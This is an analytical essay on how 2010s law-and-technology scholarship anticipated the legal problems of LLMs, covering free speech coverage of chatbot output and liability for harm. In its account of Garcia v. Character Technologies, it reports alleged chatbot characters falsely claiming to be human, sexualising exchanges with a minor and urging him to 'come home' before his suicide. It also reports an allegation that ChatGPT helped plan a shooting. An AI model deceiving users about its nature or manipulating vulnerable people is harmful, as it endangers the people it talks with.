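# How Well Law-and-Technology Scholarship of the 2010s Anticipated the Problems of Large Language Models

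## The legal scholarship of the 2010s and how to judge its foresight

Between about 2010 and 2020, legal scholars, most of them in the United States and Canada, wrote about machines that act without step-by-step human direction. They had in mind drones, driverless cars, care robots, trading programs, and software that ranks search results or scores loan applicants. They asked who should pay when such a machine hurts someone, whether its output counts as speech, who owns what it makes, and whether the law needs a new category for it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and lawyers were soon asking the same questions about a kind of machine hardly any of these scholars had described. The scholars had published their expectations beforehand, so anyone can compare them with what happened.

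### What a large language model is

A large language model (LLM) is a system that engineers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so the penalty is about 1.6 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.2, and about 0.7 if it gave it 0.5. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Further training, on sample answers and on people's ratings of answers, turns the model into an assistant that converses and carries out tasks.

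The basic procedure does not look up or check facts, so an LLM can produce a false sentence about a real person as fluently as a true one. It may also answer the same question differently on two occasions. People use the same general-purpose model to draft contracts, to write code and for company when they are lonely, and its developer does not choose these uses one by one.

The machines that lawyers studied in the 2010s were easier to get hold of.

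| System | What comes out | What gives a lawyer a grip |
|---|---|---|
| Search ranking | An order for pages that other people wrote | Each page has an author |
| Credit scoring | A number about one person | A decision, and someone who can contest it |
| Drone or driverless car | Movement | A collision, at a place and a time |
| Care robot | Movement and some company | A body in a room, sold for a known purpose |
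| LLM | New text on almost any subject | A developer, a user, and a sentence that neither of them wrote |

Credit scoring is the standard example of a predictive system, one that outputs a score or classification about a person or thing. The label can mislead, since an LLM also works by prediction. But a predictive system picks from a range of answers that its designers fixed in advance, such as a number between 300 and 850 or a choice of "approve" or "refuse", while a generative system such as an LLM composes something new. The two categories can overlap, because a bank could ask an LLM to score its applicants, but the distinction matters a good deal for rules that lawmakers wrote with scores in mind.

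OpenAI announced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019 and at first withheld the full version for fear of misuse. GPT-3, with 175 billion, followed in May 2020, and ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Most of the scholarship predates all three. Its central theoretical exchange took place in 2015, and its main annual conference had met seven times by the end of 2018. Law professors who did not foresee LLMs in 2015 were in much the same position as most computer scientists.

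### From cyberlaw to robot law

Robot law took its methods from cyberlaw, the legal scholarship on the Internet that began in the mid-1990s. Cyberlaw's early puzzles arose because the Internet crossed borders. One American court had to decide whether a website's Californian owner could be sued in Pennsylvania because people there could reach the site. Another had to decide whether to enforce a French judgment against Yahoo! over the sale of Nazi paraphernalia on its site.

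Ryan Calo's *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) is the fullest statement of what scholars of robot law hoped to learn from the history of cyberlaw. Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, traced cyberlaw's disputes to a few qualities that set the Internet apart from telephones and computers: it connects people cheaply at any distance, lets them make things together, and gives whoever runs the system unusual control over them. By 2015, he thought, these debates were mature enough that every participant knew the standard arguments. He proposed identifying the distinctive qualities of robots before disputes over them arose, because he thought lawyers who understood a technology's challenges at the outset would have a better chance of writing sensible rules for it.

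By then the field already had its own conference. In November 2011 Calo (2011) had circulated *We Robot*, a call for papers for a conference of that name to be held the following April at the University of Miami's law school. The journalist Wendy Grossman, who has followed the conference since it began, names Michael Froomkin of Miami, Calo, and Ian Kerr of the University of Ottawa as its founders in netwars' *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (2026). The University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot* page credits Froomkin alone. The founders wanted lawyers and engineers to think together, early, about the conflicts that robots would bring. Grossman titled her report on the first meeting "A really fancy hammer with a gun", a phrase she took from the roboticist Bill Smart.

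The format suited slow argument. According to We Robot's *Program* (2019), participants read the papers a month ahead. Instead of the author presenting the paper, a discussant summarised and criticised it, the author replied briefly, and the audience took over the discussion. In 2016 the three founders published a collection, *Robot Law*, drawn mainly from past meetings. The conference deliberately focused on the near term. Stanford Law School's *We Robot* (2013) announced that the second conference would deal with the "immediate commercial prospects of robotics".

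### Calo's three qualities

Calo began by defining a robot as something that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on the world, a definition on which he found some measure of consensus. A laptop with a camera is not a robot because it does not act, and a remote-controlled car is not a robot because a person does the processing. On whether a machine can act without moving anything, Calo's working answer was that it has to change its environment directly, and that a system does not become a robot "merely by providing information in an intelligible format".

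Read strictly, that definition excludes a chatbot. But Calo treated acting as a matter of degree. He imagined a projected human figure that walks around a room, talks with visitors and can order takeaway food on a line of credit, and wrote that it would be "somewhat arbitrary purism" to deny that such a system acts. An LLM with a web browser and a payment card is close to this.

From the definition he moved to three qualities that he expected to drive the law.

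*Embodiment* means that robots act physically. Their software can be sent and changed as easily as any other data, but robots can also injure people. This mattered to Calo because American courts and Congress had shielded the makers of software and websites from most liability when the harm was lost files or harmful words, and he doubted that this protection would last once software could cause physical injuries.

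Calo used *emergence* to mean robot behavior that nobody planned and that is often useful. He preferred the word to "autonomy", which suggests that a machine decides things, and he saw little to gain from pretending that the robots of his day had intentions. Criminal law depends on what a defendant intended or knew, contract law on whether two parties agreed, and tort law (the law of civil wrongs) on what a careful person could have foreseen. All of these are hard to establish when the designer wanted the machine to do something unexpected. Calo noticed that the first legal disputes over emergence concerned speech, including creative software and the output of algorithms.

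*Social valence* means that people respond to robots as social beings. Calo's example was soldiers who put themselves in danger to save a military robot. He cited a team of psychologists and engineers who wanted a new category for such machines, somewhere between an object and an agent. He argued that the qualities reinforce one another, so people treat a machine as alive when it has a body and seems to act spontaneously.

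LLMs show a great deal of emergence and social valence but have no body. They fit Calo's scheme poorly, because he reserved the "most acute challenges" for systems that are both emergent and physically embodied. They also fit poorly with his account of social valence, since people have grown attached to plain text on a screen.

Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, wrote in the 1960s that he was radical about what computers would come to do and conservative about how much they would change economic life. Calo reversed this. He called himself conservative about technology and expected robotics to improve "mostly in ways that solve known technical challenges and reduce costs". Little in the literature gave him confidence that AI would approximate human intelligence in the foreseeable future. He was bolder about the consequences, expecting deep legal tension long before anything out of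 science fiction arrived.

Simon's bet on the technology has held up better than Calo's caution, but the caution was useful. It kept Calo away from puzzles such as a conscious machine that claims a right to copy itself and then demands a vote for every copy, which he described only to show how quickly such speculation moves beyond the law. It also limited him to what engineers already knew how to improve, which did not include fluent, open-ended writing.

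### Balkin's reply

In *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, praised Calo's account as the likely starting point for future work but rejected its central idea. He denied that a technology has essential qualities that lawyers can identify apart from how people use it. He pointed out that thirty years earlier, people might have called making calls away from home the essential feature of a mobile phone. In 1991, they might have said that the Internet was essentially borderless and anonymous. By 1999, it was clear that governments could control much of the traffic, and a few years later the striking thing about the Internet was how easily it let strangers organise. On this view, Calo's own list of Internet qualities was hindsight, based on two decades of people finding out what the network was good for.

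Balkin then turned to embodiment, noting that computers have always had bodies and that a dropped laptop can break a toe. Calo was really concerned with harm from programming and interaction, which can be physical, financial or emotional. Physical injury stood out to lawyers only because courts and Congress had already limited liability for the other kinds. Embodiment therefore seemed to be a distinctive quality of robots largely because of the state of American law in 2015.

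Balkin argued that lawyers should not separate robots sharply from AI, and he expected the boundary to blur. Algorithms, he wrote, can "threaten, entertain, copy, defame, defraud, warn, console, or seduce", and AI agents would "churn out novels" as well as spy on people. He focused on two problems rather than on the technology's qualities. The first was how to divide rights and duties among human beings when a machine creates something or hurts someone. The second was the "substitution effect", people's tendency to let machines stand in for humans or animals for some purposes but not others.

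Events have supported Balkin's view of the boundary between robots and AI. His 2015 list of verbs roughly covers the lawsuits and scandals around chatbots, none of which required a physical robot. Calo's position was closer to Balkin's than their dispute suggests. Both wrote that legal debate follows the experiences a technology makes possible rather than its precise architecture, and both saw a continuum between robots and AI.

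Balkin's view also has a drawback. If what matters about a technology keeps changing with use, a scholar can hardly be wrong about it in advance or tell a legislature what to prepare for. Calo's list of qualities can be wrong, and one of them, embodiment, largely failed as a guide to chatbots. His scheme is therefore more useful to test, even where Balkin's is safer to hold.

### Four tests and four verdicts

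Legal foresight can be right in one way and wrong in another, so this section judges it by four separate tests instead of a single grade.

- **Was the problem named?** The scholar described the harm or the legal question, before it arose, in enough detail that a later reader could have said "this did not happen".
- **Did the framing fit?** The framing is the category, analogy or concept through which the scholar proposed to see the problem. It fits if it still describes the facts with an LLM in the robot's place, and if it leads a lawyer to the right question.
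- **Did the remedy work?** Someone adopted the proposed rule, or one close to it, and it did roughly what its author expected.
- **Did courts or lawmakers use the work?** They cited it, or visibly took over its terms. A statute that merely resembles an article does not pass, since legislators can reach an obvious idea without help from law professors.

Each test gets one of four verdicts. *Held* means that the evidence up to December 2026 supports the scholar's claim. *Held in part* means that a substantial part of the claim held up and another did not. *Failed* means that events contradicted the claim, or that the framing led lawyers to look in the wrong place. *Untested* means that no court, legislature or event has yet tested the claim. This verdict is common because most proposed remedies are never tried, and it does not imply failure.

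One error in judging foresight is to count vague statements as hits. A statement is a forecast only if we can describe an outcome that would have proved it wrong. Calo's prediction that widespread robotics would "create deep social, cultural, economic, and of course legal tensions" is true, but it would have been just as true of railways. Balkin's remark that AI agents would write novels and defame people deserves credit because it could have turned out false.

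The other error is to remember only the papers that look right today. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, which Calo and four colleagues brought to We Robot in 2018, seems prophetic now that attackers hide instructions in text that LLMs read. The same programme included papers on truck drivers, factory robots in East Asia and the design of cities for autonomous machines. Judging the field by the first paper alone would exaggerate its foresight. Choosing the sample of papers before looking for successes avoids this error.

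The scholars were aware of the difficulty. At the 2019 meeting, Stephanie Ballard and Calo presented a paper on forecasting as a method for robot law. By then, researchers in the wider field of anticipatory governance were already asking how institutions could foresee and steer a technology while it could still change.

### A count of the We Robot papers

The conference offers a sample that nobody chose with chatbots in mind. Full lists of papers exist for six meetings between 2012 and 2020:

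- the We Robot (2012) programme
- the We Robot (2014) programme
- the recordings in Tech Policy Lab's *Watch We Robot 2015* (2015)
- the We Robot (2016) programme
- Stanford Law School's *We Robot 2018* (2018)
- the University of Ottawa's *Papers discussed as part of the virtual edition of We Robot 2020* (2020)

The count excludes three years because the available sources lack complete lists of papers. Robohub's *We Robot* (2013) covers recorded sessions and is not the official programme, netwars describes the 2017 meeting without listing its papers, and the 2019 programme does not name the papers from two panels. Excluding demonstrations, posters, workshops and panels without papers as well leaves 83 papers.

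A paper counts if the problem described in its title, and in its abstract where there is one, would also arise with a chatbot that has no body or sensors and can only exchange text, and if the problem depends on that exchange. Papers on robots or automation at large do not count, and neither do papers on jobs, taxes or liability in general, because they would have looked right whatever kind of machine had been developed. Papers about scoring or classifying people are also excluded.

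| Meeting | Papers | Problem also arises with text alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 13 | 2 |
| 2014 | 15 | 2 |
| 2015 | 11 | 3 |
| 2016 | 11 | 1 |
| 2018 | 16 | 4 |
| 2020 | 17 | 2 |
| All six | 83 | 14 |

That is 17 per cent of the papers. In 2012 Jason Millar and Kerr wrote about handing decisions over to expert machines, and Kate Darling wrote about legal rights for social robots. In 2014 Kerr and Carissima Mathen wrote about machines as judges in *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, and Kevin Bankston and Amie Stepanovich wrote about the automated surveillance of private communications. In 2015 Darling wrote about describing robots in human terms, Woodrow Hartzog about unfair and deceptive robots, and Karen Levy and Tim Hwang about whether the law should regulate how a machine presents itself as well as what it can do.

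Helen Norton and Toni Massaro wrote the only 2016 paper in this set, on free speech rights for AI. The 2018 papers are the one on tricking robots, Madeline Lamo and Calo's on anonymous robot speech, Francis Shen's on AI companions for prisoners in solitary confinement, and Froomkin, Kerr and Joëlle Pineau's on the danger that tort law will push doctors to rely too much on machines that outperform them. In 2020 Suzie Dunn wrote on the manipulation of identity, and Andrea Slane and colleagues wrote on privacy in social technologies for older people.

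The other 69 papers are not mistakes. Four of the thirteen from 2012 dealt with military robots and four of the fifteen from 2014 with domestic drones, and both kinds of machine did arrive. The count measures what the field studied, which was mostly machines that move.

The sample is small enough that one paper more or less shifts the result by more than a percentage point. A looser rule would include at least a dozen others, among them Madeleine Elish's on "moral crumple zones" (people who take the blame when an automated system fails), Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's on remedies for harm by robots, and Alice Xiang's on algorithmic bias, and would raise the share to about three in ten. Most papers were judged by title alone, and another reader would classify some of them differently.

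The programmes also reflect a committee's taste. The We Robot organisers accepted fewer than one in five proposals for 2019 (We Robot, 2019). Leaving that year out removes at least one clear case from the tally, Carys Craig and Kerr's *Death of the AI Author* (We Robot, 2019).

We Robot was only part of the field. As examples of scholars already working on machine expression, Calo cited Annemarie Bridy on copyright in works by creative software, and Tim Wu and Stuart Benjamin on algorithms and the First Amendment. Their articles appeared in law reviews in 2012 and 2013, and none of them is in the six lists.

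## Whether a machine's output is protected speech

Wu and Benjamin were writing about the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars government from abridging the freedom of speech. Lawyers distinguish coverage, which is whether the amendment applies to a communication at all, from protection, which is whether it shields a covered communication from restriction or liability. Courts enforce contracts and wills and punish perjury without any free speech analysis, so these fall outside coverage even though they consist of words. A newspaper's false story about a politician is covered, but the newspaper may still have to pay damages.

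Whether the First Amendment covers a chatbot's output largely determines how a legislature can regulate chatbots. Suppose a state forbids them to discuss suicide with anyone under 18. If their output is covered, the law restricts speech because of its subject, and the state will usually have to show a compelling interest and a rule that restricts no more speech than necessary, a test few laws survive. If the output is not covered, the state needs only a rational reason. Coverage also matters in private lawsuits, because American courts treat an award of damages for harmful words as a government restriction on speech. If the output is covered, a chatbot company may be able to end a negligence suit before a jury hears any evidence.

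### Search results as a newspaper

Search engines were the first machines to raise this question in earnest. In 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma ruled against Search King, a firm that sold better positions in Google's results and sued when Google demoted its clients. The court held that Google's rankings were opinions and therefore had full constitutional protection. In a 2012 white paper for Google, the law professor Eugene Volokh and the lawyer Donald Falk made a better argument for this conclusion. They argued that Google selects and ranks web pages much as a newspaper's editors choose the day's most important stories for the front page, so it should have the same rights.

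Benjamin argued from doctrine rather than by analogy. He read the Supreme Court's cases as requiring a speaker who chooses to send a message that listeners can recognise. He thought search results meet this standard because Google uses them to convey its views on which pages are good or useful. On this reading, existing law already covers most of what algorithms produce.

Tim Wu, in *Machine Speech* (2013), rejected both arguments. A newspaper usually commissions its articles and always stands behind them, so readers attribute them to the newspaper, but nobody attributes a page to Google because Google lists it. When it wanted immunity from suit, Google had repeatedly denied responsibility for the pages it linked to. Wu thought Benjamin's standard described what the Supreme Court says but came nowhere near describing what courts do. A political assassination also sends a clear message, yet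 it is not protected speech. Wu added that if a ranking conveys the idea of usefulness, so does his coffeemaker.

Volokh and Falk did well on search. In 2014 Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, cited their white paper in support when he dismissed a suit by pro-democracy writers who accused the Chinese search engine Baidu of leaving their work out of its results.

### Wu's line between tools and speech

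Wu's own theory starts with the modern car alarm, which runs a program that determines when to sound and sends a message everyone nearby understands. A standard based on messages would therefore give constitutional rights to an "electronic annoyance device". Wu argued that this standard leaves out function. Copyright law doesn't protect a car engine, even one that looks like a sculpture, because its designer was trying to power a car. Wu thought courts had long applied a similar rule to speech without naming it.

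The rule excludes two groups. The first is carriers and conduits, such as telephone companies and typewriters, which handle other people's words mechanically. The second is communicative tools, which use words to get something done. Navigational charts are the standard example, and Wu put Google Maps walking directions in the same group after a woman followed them onto a freeway and a car hit her. Everything that carries someone's ideas, such as a blog post or a modern video game, is a "speech product" and is covered.

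Wu also asked whether the machine could be the speaker, and used the case of Blackie the Talking Cat to argue that it could not. Blackie's owners had trained him to produce sounds like "I love you" and asked passers-by for donations. When the city of Augusta, Georgia, demanded a business licence, they sued, partly on the cat's behalf. In 1983 a federal appeals court held that Blackie was not a person and so had no rights under the Bill of Rights. Wu wrote that computers were in the same position. A company is a legal person, though, so protection depends on whether the output belongs to the company.

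The hardest case Wu considered was the automated concierge, a program that recommends books, songs or restaurants. His rule of thumb was that a program is a tool if it "merely tells the user about himself", as when it builds a playlist from songs he already likes. It becomes more like speech as the programmer adds his own opinions and tries to influence the user, as in Wu's example of a restaurant guide whose author disdains New American cooking and adores French. Wu also asked whether the First Amendment would limit a product liability suit if a concierge's advice led to an injury.

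Wu qualified his distinction in two ways. The First Amendment applies whenever a government sets out to censor, whatever the medium, so Congress could not order Google to bury pages critical of Congress. A medium can also change category. In 1982 a federal court compared video games to pinball and denied them First Amendment coverage, but by 2011 games had plots and characters, and the Supreme Court held that they were speech.

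### The argument from listeners

Other scholars focused on the audience. In *Siri-ously?*, Massaro and Norton (2016) found few barriers in existing doctrine to covering the speech of an AI, even one with no identifiable and accountable human creator. They argued, as Norton did again in *Robotic Speakers and Human Listeners* (2018), that most of the usual justifications for free speech concern its benefits to listeners. Speech helps citizens govern themselves, exposes people to ideas and informs their choices. Even the theory based on distrust of government mostly aims to protect listeners from official control. Only the argument from self-expression requires a human speaker.

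The argument also supports regulation. Government may ban misleading advertisements because they are of no use to consumers, and it may require doctors to be accurate with patients. Norton would let it regulate machine speech in the same way, to protect people from coercion, deception and discrimination, and require machines to disclose that they are machines.

In *Siri-ously 2.0* (2017), Massaro, Norton and Kaminski wrote about "strong AI", meaning hypothetical machines that can actually think, and were careful to say that they were not describing the state of technology. They did not need to limit their argument this way. If the value to the listener is what counts, a useful sentence from a program that understands nothing has as good a claim to protection as one from a mind. Their argument, made five years before ChatGPT, therefore fitted LLMs, though they applied it to machines that might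 never exist.

### A chatbot under Wu's test

Wu's article offers several ways to tell a tool from a speech product. An LLM chatbot gives each of them a divided answer.

| Wu's question | Towards speech | Towards a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company select the content and stand behind it? | People say "ChatGPT said", as they do of a newspaper | Nobody at the company has read the answer |
| Does the program serve the user or try to persuade him? | It can argue, console and flatter | The user sets the task |
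| Does a recommendation come from the programmer or from the user's own data? | The company shaped the manner of the answer in training | The company holds no opinion on the restaurant |
| Is the advice like a book or like a doctor's consultation? | The same model answers everyone | The answer fits one person's circumstances |

Wu's rule for concierges fails for LLMs because it assumes that an opinion comes from either the programmer or the user. Someone who asks an LLM for the best restaurant in New York gets an answer shaped by the writing and ratings of many strangers. The answer may well be snobbish about New American cooking, but that opinion did not come from the programmer.

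Wu's approach is also hard to apply to LLMs because he classified programs, and one LLM can produce walking directions, a sonnet and a draft contract in the same conversation. A court could classify each answer separately, which would follow his reasoning closely, but a company would not know in advance which of its product's answers the Constitution protected. A judge who found this unworkable could rely instead on Wu's remark that a company with too mechanical a relationship to information is not a speaker. That would classify nearly all chatbot output, including the sonnet, as a tool.

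Benjamin's standard is less generous than it looks, because it requires a person to choose the message. Google's engineers did this by choosing what counted as a good page, whereas an LLM's developer chooses a general manner of answering but not the message.

### Two answers after ChatGPT

Once people were using LLMs, scholars returned to the question of whether a machine's output is protected speech. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson leaned towards First Amendment coverage. They agreed that the program has no rights of its own and gave some weight to its creators' rights, but they relied mainly on users' rights to read what the program writes and to use it to produce their own speech.

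Peter Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) argues that a chatbot's output is not protected because no one with rights is communicating through it. Video game designers have something to convey, but companies build chatbots to be able to say almost anything, including much that no one at the company has thought of or would endorse. In Salib's view, the output is not the company's speech, just as a child's words are not her parents' speech. It is not the user's speech either, because the user only asked the question. Salib still thinks courts should review laws on chatbot output, since these laws burden people who want to read it. He would apply the milder standard used for rules on loudspeakers and other aids to speech.

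Salib disagrees with Volokh and his co-authors about whether a right to listen requires a speaker who also has rights. The best precedent for Volokh's side is a 1965 Supreme Court decision that struck down a law obstructing the delivery of foreign communist propaganda by post. The decision relied on the First Amendment rights of American readers, since the foreign authors had none to assert. A defender of Salib can reply that the propaganda still had an author who meant something by it. No Supreme Court case settles whether that matters, because until recently fluent text always had an author.

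### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered whether a machine's output is protected speech in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Because she was ruling on a motion to dismiss, she had to accept the facts alleged by the plaintiff, Megan Garcia, as true.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a conversational LLM at Google, which declined to release it in 2021 on safety grounds. They left and founded Character Technologies. Its app, Character.AI, lets users chat with characters, some modelled on fiction and some presented as therapists. The characters typed with visible pauses, wrote "Uhm", and often insisted they were real people. The app was rated suitable for children of twelve.

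Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he downloaded the app in April 2023. He talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the exchanges were sexual. Within months he had withdrawn from his family and left the basketball team, and he wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character he felt he had fallen in love with. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later, exchanged messages with the character, which asked him to "come home", and died by suicide moments afterwards.

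Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants replied that the First Amendment barred every claim and that an app is not a product. *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* (Bomboy, 2025) set out both sides' arguments on speech before the ruling. Those arguments followed the scholarship closely. The company invoked "the rights of listeners to receive speech regardless of its source". Garcia's lawyers answered that an LLM has no intentions and so sends no message, and they cited Blackie. The company's lawyers dismissed that precedent as three cursory sentences in a humorous footnote.

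Conway held first that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. Litigants normally cannot claim other people's rights, but the Supreme Court has relaxed this rule for sellers. It let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law that allowed women to buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. Character Technologies had the same relationship with its users as the vendor had with its customers.

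That gave the company the right to make the argument, but it lost. It had compared its characters to characters in video games, and video games are speech. Conway wrote that the defendants had to show how the two are alike, and that they had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She reasoned that output must be expressive to be speech, and was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the company's output was speech.

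Conway turned for guidance to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case on state laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The majority treated a platform's selection of posts as expressive. Barrett agreed, and asked how much human choice has to remain. An algorithm that a company writes to remove posts supporting some position carries out the company's own choice. An algorithm that shows each user whatever he will probably like may be different, which is close to Wu's point about the concierge that tells the user about himself. And if the owners ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and an LLM decides what that means, Barrett doubted whether a person with First Amendment rights had chosen anything. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like this last example.

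Conway's analogy to Barrett's concurrence is weaker than she made it seem. Barrett asked whether a platform speaks when its software removes other people's posts. Conway had just let the company rely on its users' rights as listeners, which Barrett's hypothetical does not address. A judge may reasonably say that a right to receive speech requires speech, but the concurrence does not show that a listener's right requires a human choice behind every sentence.

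Conway also allowed the product liability claims to go ahead, and dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, so she separated the app from what the characters expressed. Under product liability, Garcia could sue over the app's lack of age checks, reporting tools and a way to exclude indecent content, and over the programming of human mannerisms, but not over ideas. This separation works well enough for a missing age check, but it is harder to apply to the mannerisms because an LLM shows them by writing words.

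### Reactions and the cases of 2026

Free speech advocates attacked the ruling at once. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the court's answer "certainly unfortunate". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, pointed to the words "at this stage", which defence lawyers might take as an invitation to try again later in the case. The company asked permission for an immediate appeal, and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) supported the request. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* argues that people use AI to create expression as they use any other tool, and that higher courts should not have to wait years to say so.

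The sharpest objection, made by Volokh and repeated by Bambauer in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, was that if chatbot output is not speech, Florida could ban ChatGPT from criticising its governor. Florida obviously could not do this. The example is a good reason to reject a total exclusion, which Conway had not adopted, but it does not prove that all output is covered. Wu had dealt with the same problem in 2013. On his account, a law passed in order to censor triggers the First Amendment even where the communication itself would not.

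The case settled in January 2026, before an appeals court had ruled on the issue. Conway's order does not bind other judges, and she decided less than either side wanted. Other courts have not agreed on an answer. Mondaq's *Are AI chatbots protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts Conway's order with a defamation case against OpenAI in Georgia, in which a state judge seemed more willing to apply free speech principles to a chatbot.

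The next test may come from a lawsuit over the shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. The widow of a man who died there alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). By mid-October 2026 she had told the court that the company could not use the First Amendment as a defense, and the dispute was still open (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A survivor, Reese Gourley, had filed his own suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

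These suits raise the coverage issue more directly than Garcia's did. Her complaint was largely about how the company had designed a companion for children, whereas help with planning an attack lies in the content of the answers. Conway's distinction between an app and its ideas is therefore of little help to these plaintiffs. Florida has also sued OpenAI. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned that case to the state courts in September 2026. The ruling settled where the case would be heard but did not decide the speech issue.

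### The four tests

Scholars of the 2010s identified the problem. In 2013 Wu asked whether the First Amendment would limit a product liability suit over a program's harmful advice. Twelve years later Conway heard almost exactly that case, except that the program was a companion rather than a concierge. Massaro and Norton also accurately described the difficulty with LLM output, which is that the AI has no accountable human creator, although they expected it to arise with a different machine.

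The framings fit language models in part. The listener framing applies to chatbots unchanged, and Character Technologies built its defence on it. The newspaper, chosen-message and speech-product framings all depend on a person having selected the content. They worked for search engines, where engineers decided what to reward, but they give a court no answer when nobody selected the sentence.

The remedy is untested. No court has used Wu's functionality doctrine to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech, and *Garcia* ended before a court could consider how far the government may regulate such output for listeners' benefit.

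Courts made some use of this scholarship. Judge Furman relied on Volokh and Falk in a 2014 case about search results. Judge Conway's order in *Garcia* cites none of the 2010s scholars discussed here. The only law review article on AI it cites is from 2024, and she used it to define an LLM. A footnote mentions Blackie, the talking cat, but his case was a precedent of Conway's own appeals court, and Garcia's lawyers could have found it without Wu.

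## Who is liable when a chatbot defames or injures someone

Garcia's product claims survived in 2025 because Judge Conway treated at least part of a chatbot app as a product. Software companies had seldom faced such claims, and for decades people who lost money or files because a program failed had little chance of compensation from its maker. Calo explained in 2015 how software companies came to have this protection and predicted that robots would end it. It is now under heavy pressure from chatbots instead.

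### Why software companies seldom paid

Calo began with early computers, which crashed often. A crash could involve the computer's maker, several software developers and a user who had installed the programs badly. Judges did not want to divide the blame among them. They enforced warranty terms that limited sellers' liability. They also applied the economic loss rule, under which a buyer who loses only money because of a defective product must rely on his contract and cannot sue in tort. In 1994 a federal appeals court used the rule against a trucking company that had lost data on a failed IBM machine. By 2015, Calo thought, hardly anyone would think of suing Microsoft because Word froze and destroyed a manuscript.

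In 1996 Congress added its own protection, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If one Facebook user defrauds another through the site, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook. Congress reasoned that such a service is not really the speaker, and that the threat of lawsuits would force it to police everything its users wrote.

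Calo argued that courts and Congress could be this generous because only information was at stake. Robots run on the same kind of software, with the same mix of authors and the same bugs, but a robot can break someone's leg. The economic loss rule does not apply to physical injury, and courts had already let people sue when a software fault hurt them. Congress would also find it hard to give robot makers an immunity like Section 230, which was justified largely on free speech grounds. Calo noted that the usual answer to bad speech is more speech, but "the solution to arson is not more fire". He concluded that the compromises of the 1990s would "plausibly unwind in the coming decades".

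Calo also saw that some victims might be unable to use strict product liability, which makes the seller of a defective product pay without proof of carelessness. It applies only to products, and courts had generally taken that to mean tangible things. His example, borrowed from Nora Engstrom's essay on 3D printing, was an encyclopedia of mushrooms that was wrong about which ones were poisonous. Two readers ate mushrooms they had picked and needed liver transplants. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that they could not use strict liability against the publisher because the book's ideas were not a product. Calo thought the same might be true for someone hurt by an object printed at home from a downloaded design, and he left open whether courts would treat robot software the same way.

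The main argument is weak at one step, because if the economic loss rule never covered bodily injury, the old protection never extended to robots that injure people and does not have to unwind. Car cases support this. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash of a car running its Autopilot driver-assistance system, and the plaintiffs needed no new legal theory to win. The old protection comes under strain only when software injures people solely by supplying information. The mushroom book was an example of this, but Calo used it to make a point about printers.

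### Harm that nobody planned

Calo also worried that emergence would make fault hard to prove, and he noted that foreseeability limits what a defendant must pay even under strict liability. A victim would then have a real injury that the law could not attribute to anyone.

One of Calo's examples, which involved only text, was a Twitter account that the comedian Stephen Colbert set up in 2013. It took film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and swapped in the names of Fox News personalities. One tweet had Sarah Palin wandering the streets at night in search of her lover, and another implied that the anchor Bill Hemmer had taken communion while drunk. People who knew the joke could see it was satire, but Calo observed that even a program this simple could produce a sentence that would be defamatory if a person had said it. A court would then have to hold someone responsible for a result they had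 not specifically intended, or leave the victim without recourse.

Calo suggested that tort law might come to rely less on foreseeability and more on managing risk, as environmental and financial regulators do. He also raised the possibility of a minor criminal offence for deploying a machine capable of a particular harm, if that harm then occurs.

Balkin put more weight on the number of people involved. He wrote that some injury is foreseeable whenever a new technology arrives, but that the people who designed the hardware, wrote the operating system, added the programs and sold the result may not each be able to foresee how and when it will happen. The traditional answer is to hold them liable regardless of fault, which he worried might stifle a young industry.

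He also expected "considerable opportunism" in the arguments people would make about robots and AI. They would play down a system's unpredictability to claim credit and legal protection for its valuable output, then stress that unpredictability to disown the system when it caused harm, such as by infringing a copyright or defaming someone.

### Three proposed remedies

David Vladeck, a Georgetown law professor who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, made a more specific proposal for driverless cars in *Machines Without Principals* (2014). He thought ordinary product liability could handle most crashes, because investigators would usually find a human error in the design or manufacture. He proposed that the makers pay even when nobody could explain a crash. His reasons were that the victim has done nothing wrong, the makers can spread the cost through the price of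 their cars, and nobody has to pay experts to look for a cause they may never find. Vladeck did not share Balkin's worry, because he thought a predictable rule would be better for innovation than an uncertain one.

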